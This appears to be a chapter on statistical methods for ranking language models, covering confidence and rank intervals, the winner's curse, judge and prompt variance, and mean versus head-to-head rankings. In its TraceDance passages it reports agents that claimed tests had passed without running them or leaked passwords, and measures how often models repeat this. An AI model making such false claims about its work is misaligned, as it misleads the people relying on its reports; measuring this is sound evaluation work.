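Dreadnought has the higher mean on two of the three benchmarks, and both of its leads are slightly larger than Galleon's lead on MATH. But Galleon's lead is the only one whose confidence interval excludes zero. On MGSM, Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points would look significant if we ignored the grouping, because the standard errors would then be 0.9% for each model and about 1.0% for the gap.

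Reporting the correlation lets readers check the arithmetic. With standard errors of 3.2% and 3.0% and a correlation of 0.64, the formula gives a standard error of 2.6% for the HumanEval difference, not the reported 2.1%. The interval should be somewhat wider, but the conclusion doesn't change.

A paper that compares two models on ROUGE can use the same layout, with the paired difference in ROUGE in place of the percentages. The second table grows quickly as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models at once.

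## What goes wrong when models are ranked by mean score alone?

A ranked list shows the order of the mean scores but not the gaps between them or the uncertainty in each one. A model ranks first whether it leads by five points or by a tenth of a point.

### Positions that the scores can't support

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task step by step with tools such as a file editor. The researchers took recordings of real sessions in which an agent had made a mistake, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them, and cut each recording just before the mistake. Each model then supplied the next step. Three judge models scored that step from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 counted as a pass. The examples form 107 small benchmarks, most of which cover one kind of mistake each.

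| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval | Listed rank | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7 to 38.2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8 to 34.0 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 24.2 to 33.2 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 24.3 to 32.8 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 23.4 to 31.1 | 5 | 2 to 5 |

The other four models had pass rates from 22.9% to 23.5%, and all of them had a rank interval of 6 to 9.

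A *rank interval* is the range of positions a model could plausibly hold, given the data. Min and colleagues estimated these intervals with the bootstrap. They resampled the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times, calculated every model's pass rate and position each time, and took the range of the middle 95% of each model's positions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is second on the list and GPT-5.6-Sol is fifth, but only 2.1 points separate them. Any of the four models from second to fifth place could plausibly be second, third or fourth.

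The score intervals alone would also have misled a reader about first place. Claude Opus 4.8's interval overlaps DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by more than five points, yet Claude came first in 99.9% of the redraws. The 95% interval for its 4.2-point lead runs from 1.7 to 6.6, which implies a standard error of about 1.25 points. The standard error would be 3.4 points if the two scores were independent, but each redraw used the same benchmarks for every model, so the differences are paired.

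Some leaderboards already show how uncertain their rankings are. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), the report of a competition to detect invented content in the output of image-reading models, lists a rank interval for every entry and the probability that it beats the entry below. For the top English systems, this probability is 0.32 to 0.45. The column may instead hold the probability that the two entries swap places, since a figure under 0.5 would otherwise mean that the lower entry usually wins. Either way, the order of neighbouring top entries is not far from chance, and the organisers warn against drawing fine distinctions from it.

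### Why the winner's score is usually too high

Suppose ten models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 50%. Every score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in each score comes from questions that are easy or hard for all ten, which moves their scores up and down together. The other half moves each score separately, with a standard deviation of 1.6 × √0.5, or about 1.1 points. On average, the largest of ten independent draws from a bell-shaped curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so the leader would typically score about 51.7%. With 100 equal models, it would score about 52.8%. No model is better than another, but the one that was luckiest with these questions tops the list, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

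Luck can also hide a real difference. If one of the ten models were truly 1 point better than the rest, it would rank first only about 31% of the time. Chance variation between runs, which ReasonBENCH measured, adds to the problem.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 workshop paper, measured how often this happens on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. When the researchers redrew the prompts, the listed winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. A rate near zero is not that strange, because a random pick among 35 almost equal models would find the best one about 3% of the time.

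The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a set of plausible winners, using a method called *multiple comparisons with the best*. A typical version resamples the prompts many times, using the same sample for every model, and records how far the gaps between models' scores move by chance. It then sets one margin that covers the largest movement in 95% of the resamples. The method excludes a model only if another model leads it by more than this margin. Because no model is truly ahead of the best one, only an unusually large chance movement could exclude the best model, and that happens at most about 5% of the time.

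In the workshop paper's tests, the set contained between 8 and 35 models and included the true best one at least 95% of the time. A set that large means the benchmark has too few prompts to separate its members, not that they are equally good. Someone choosing a model could reasonably pick the cheapest or fastest member, or test a few of them on examples from the intended job.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck is in the winning score itself. Their main case is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software-repair tasks, on which they compared 173 entries. Two tied for first place with 79.2%. The estimate takes five steps:

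1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement.
2. Rank all 173 entries on those tasks.
3. Take the entry that came top and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck is larger in a smaller sample.

The result was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when several entries are equally good, because one of them will lead on the published tasks by chance. A full-size redraw would preserve part of that lead as if it were real, but the noise in a smaller draw is large enough to hide it.

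To test the correction for the winner's curse, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. Using only half the tasks exaggerates the curse by a factor of about 1.4, so the 2.38-point error is larger than it would be on the full benchmarks. The correction can also overshoot when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

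An inflation of 0.9 points is large compared with the gains on leaderboards. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The inflation was largest on a LiveBench test of instruction following, which has only 50 tasks. The leader's score there fell from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of the 81 models were in the leading group.

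A developer can produce the same effect deliberately. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one company privately tested 27 versions of a model there before publishing one, which took second place. If 27 versions are equally good, the best of their scores will be, on average, about two standard errors above their true level.

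The lead at the top of the site can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* describes a way to find the votes that most influence the ranking. Removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top model. Removing that many at random would rarely have any effect, so the finding shows how narrow the lead was rather than how often the top model would change.

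### What an average over subjects hides

Many benchmarks combine several subjects or kinds of task, and the overall mean ranks models on that mixture. In *TraceDance*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of the examples and Kimi-K3 passed 23.3%. On examples where an error message had already explained the fix, Kimi-K3 passed 57.8% and Claude only 27.8%. If roughly a quarter of a user's cases were like this, the two models would score about the same. GPT-5.6-Sol ranked fifth overall but led on 8 of 28 kinds of behaviour.

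Kimi-K3's true advantage is probably smaller than 30 points, because the largest reversal among 28 comparisons is partly due to luck. Reversals are common, though. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared 39 models on German public-sector work and found that different models led on different tasks.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives a more careful measurement using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects from abstract algebra to virology. It analyses the answers of 15 models to 100 questions per subject, with each question asked with 100 different prompt wordings. It builds rank intervals from paired tests instead of the bootstrap. For each model, it tests whether each of the other 14 is better and whether each is worse. The model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models, and its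 worst is 15 minus the number of significantly worse ones. For example, a model with four significantly better rivals and six significantly worse ones gets a rank interval of 5 to 9.

With so many tests, some would look significant by chance. *Holm's correction* reduces this risk by making the threshold stricter. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the model being tested were no better than its rival. With 14 tests and a 2.5% error allowance on each side, the smallest p-value must be below 0.025/14, or about 0.0018. The next must be below 0.025/13, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

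The width of the intervals depends on what counts as one observation:

| One observation | Number of observations | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One question in one wording | 570,000 | clearly separate |
| One wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | almost the same as above |
| One subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | overlapping, with three models that could each be fourth |

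The gap between any two models' means is the same in all three rows, and only its standard error changes. Treating every question and wording as a separate observation shows whether a model would lead on this exact exam, while treating subjects as the observations shows whether it would lead on an exam with other subjects. The intervals are wider with subjects as the observations because models differ much more from subject to subject than from wording to wording. Having only 57 subjects doesn't explain the difference, since the intervals stayed narrow when Neuhof and Benjamini used just 57 of the wordings.

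Some subjects contribute almost nothing to the ranking. In 27 of the 57, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly have been among the top three. Including these subjects in the average shrinks the gaps between models. If one model led another by an average of 4 points on the other 30 subjects and tied with it on these 27, its overall lead would be 2.1 points.

A gap between models can also be statistically clear but too small to matter in practice. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated accuracy gaps under 2 points as negligible, the rank intervals overlapped even with 570,000 observations. They chose the 2-point margin for the demonstration, and a user with a different task might choose another.

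A user may also want to know where a model would rank on a subject that isn't in the benchmark. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives a method for estimating this with a rank interval for the whole leaderboard. The method first builds a rank interval for each model on each subject. Then, for each model, it sorts the best-rank ends of these intervals into one list and the worst-rank ends into another. With 47 subjects and the paper's settings, the model's overall interval runs from the 12th value in the first list to the 36th in the second. This interval covers the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time, provided that the new subject comes from the same population as the others.

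That is a weak guarantee, and a stronger one makes the interval much less precise. For 90% coverage with 47 subjects, the same formula picks the 1st and the 47th ends, so the interval runs from the best position the model might hold on any subject to the worst, and a single subject can make it wide. In abstract algebra, the intervals of nearly all the models overlapped, while in high-school macroeconomics the models separated into groups.

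In the same paper's simulations where some models were exactly equal, rank intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, against 98% for intervals from paired tests. The intervals in *TraceDance* come from the bootstrap, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interval of 2 to 4 may be too narrow if the models in second to fifth place are nearly equal.

### Uncertainty that more examples don't remove

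A researcher usually chooses one prompt wording, one temperature and, for open-ended tasks, one judge model, and uses them for the whole benchmark. Another reasonable choice might move every score in the same direction. Adding examples doesn't average out this shift, because each new example uses the same prompt wording and the same judge.

Suppose a judge model scores summaries with a standard deviation of 0.30 across examples, and switching to another equally sensible judge and prompt typically shifts the whole average by 0.02. The usual 95% interval counts only the first source of variation:

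| Examples | Standard error from the choice of examples | Standard error including judge and prompt | How often the usual interval contains the average over all sensible judges and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 23% |

The interval gets narrower around a value that is slightly off, so more data make it wrong more often.

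Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in real judgements. Three judge models compared the answers in 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, using five prompt wordings each. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the right value (the average over these judges and wordings) only 78% of the time. Messing's corrected intervals contained it at least 95% of the time. This is somewhat less impressive because they also allow for judges and wordings outside the study, which makes them wider than this test required.

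The correction starts from a small pilot study that varies the prompt, the judge and the temperature, and estimates how much variance each contributes. Leaving out the terms for how they interact, the variance of the average score is roughly:

(variance between examples / examples) + (variance between prompts / prompts) + (variance between judges / judges)

The error from each source shrinks only when the researcher samples more of that source, such as more judges or more prompt wordings. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular examples accounted for another 16.7%. Temperature and the overall effect of prompt wording were negligible. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

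On MMLU, which needs no judge, the choice of questions dominated, and prompt wording contributed only 2.7%. This fits Neuhof and Benjamini's results, but it depends on which wordings count as fair. Messing excluded one wording that did not ask for a letter as the answer and left many responses cut off before they gave one. Including it would have raised the share from prompts to 70%.

Developers can exploit uncorrected choices. Messing estimated how many *Elo* points a developer would gain on Chatbot Arena by testing 27 equally good versions and publishing the best. Elo is a rating borrowed from chess, in which a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of matches.

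| Who decides the matches | Gain with the 4,676 matches (typically 163 per model) | Projected gain with 3,464 matches per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

More matches remove most of the advantage when the voters are human, but about three-quarters of it remains with one judge and one prompt, because the developer can still find the version that this judge happens to score highest.

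The software around a model matters in the same way. In Messing's reanalysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals account only for variation between reruns, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published order could therefore change under another reasonable setup, though overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal.

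A fixed setup may also favour one model over another. Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *Instance-level Randomization* that different models do better with different settings, such as which worked examples the prompt contains. They propose drawing new settings for each test example, so that adding test examples also averages out the effect of the settings. The choice of a reference summary for ROUGE already works more like this, because each document has its own reference.

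### Mean, median and head-to-head wins

Even exact scores can produce more than one ranking. Here are three invented models, F, G and H, on the same five examples:

| Example | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Mean | **0.53** | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.30 |
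| Head-to-head wins (out of 10) | 5 | 4 | **6** |

Model F has the highest mean because of two excellent scores. Model G has the highest median. Model H beats each of the others on three of the five examples, but it has the lowest mean and median because it wins narrowly and loses heavily.

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, argued that researchers should rank systems by head-to-head wins. They used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system a strength such that the probability of A beating B on an example is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. They applied it to 296 combinations of dataset and metric from translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue, most of them scored by word overlap:

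| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Different winner | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

The abstract puts the share with different winners at about 30%, which may be a rough average of 18%, 40% and 41%. Reordering a small share of pairs can change many winners because each combination had about 250 pairs of systems on average, and a single swap at the top changes the winner. The disagreement was smaller on larger test sets but didn't disappear. Word-overlap metrics of the BLEU family produced the most disagreement, and BERTScore produced less. The systems date from 2021 or earlier, so these percentages are not estimates for current models.

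Peyrard and colleagues give two main arguments for comparing systems by counting the examples each one wins. First, a few extreme scores can change a mean a lot, whereas every win counts the same regardless of its margin. Second, when the mean and the win count disagree, ranking by the mean implies that the better system does worse on most examples, which they find odd.

A model that wins on most documents can reasonably rank lower by mean score. Suppose model A scores 0.80 on 90 easy documents and 0.70 on 10 hard ones, while model B scores 0.82 on the easy ones and 0.10 on the hard ones. Model B wins 90 of the 100 comparisons, but its mean is 0.75 and A's is 0.79. Peyrard and colleagues consider a case like this and reply that if hard documents matter more, the test set should contain more of them. But the test set may already have the right proportions. Counting wins ignores that B's advantage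 on each easy document is only 0.02, while its loss on each hard one is 0.60. If one document in ten really is hard, a user with this workload gets more from model A.

On benchmarks where each answer is scored right or wrong, ranking models by mean score and by head-to-head wins always gives the same order, provided a tie counts as half a win. One model beats another on an example only when it is right and the other is wrong, and it then wins by 1 point. The gap between their means is therefore the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of examples. The median is no use on these benchmarks, because it is 1 for any model that gets more than half the questions right.

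Later work has cast doubt on head-to-head rankings as a remedy. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, and the two papers on dropped votes and plausible winners found the same fragility at the top of such rankings, the second in a simulation. Neuhof and Benjamini examined TabArena, an Elo leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. Elo ranked one version of a simple nearest-neighbour method above five other models, but the rank intervals placed every version of the method among the worst across the datasets. A win count also depends on which other models are included, so adding or removing a weak model can change the order of two others.

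### When the mean is the right summary

Unlike the median or the win count, the mean gives the total score when multiplied by the number of examples. It is also the expected score on a new example drawn from the same population. If a company will summarise 10,000 documents and the value of each summary is proportional to its score, the model with the highest true mean produces the most value, however its scores are spread.

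Ranking models by mean score alone assumes that equal steps on the scale have equal value, so that an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8. It also assumes that the examples resemble the intended use in content and proportions. Both assumptions are reasonable for many right-or-wrong tests, where the mean is the share of tasks done correctly. They are harder to defend for ROUGE, where a good summary in unusual words may score only 0.3.

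The choice of ranking method matters less when the gaps between models are large. In *TraceDance*, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed in first place under five different rules for what counts as a pass, and also when the researchers removed the judge that belonged to its own model family. A lead this stable doesn't need a more elaborate ranking, though adding a rank interval takes little work. Rank intervals shouldn't replace the means because, as Neuhof and Benjamini note, ranks don't show the size of the gaps.

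A user should prefer a model with a lower mean if it avoids enough harm that the scores don't reflect. Suppose one model's summaries of medical notes average 0.80, but 5% contain a dangerous error, while another's average 0.76 and only 1% do. Over 100 summaries, the second model scores 4 points less in total and makes 4 fewer dangerous errors. It is the better choice if one such error does more harm than a perfect summary, scoring 1, does good. That is almost certainly true in a hospital, but it may not be if a person will check each summary against the original.

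*TraceDance* has a real example of this trade-off. Min and colleagues sorted the failed responses into those that repeated the mistake under test and those that avoided it but handled the situation poorly. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share that repeated the mistake gives a rough rate of bad failures:

| Model | Pass rate | Failures that repeated the mistake | Bad failures among all responses |
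|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 32.7% | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 38.5% | about 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 39.2% | about 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 34.8% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 29.8% | about 22% |

GPT-5.6-Sol has the lowest pass rate of the five, but it repeated the mistake about as rarely as Claude did. Someone who is mainly worried about leaked passwords or false claims about tests could reasonably choose it over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The difference in pass rates between the two models could be due to chance, and the paper gives no interval for the difference in bad failures.

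The bad-failure rate is itself the mean of a score that is 1 for a bad failure and 0 otherwise. A user who can choose a penalty for bad failures can subtract it from the score of each example that has one, then rank the models by their mean adjusted scores. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes many examples, however. A model that makes no dangerous errors in 100 summaries could still have a true error rate of about 3%.
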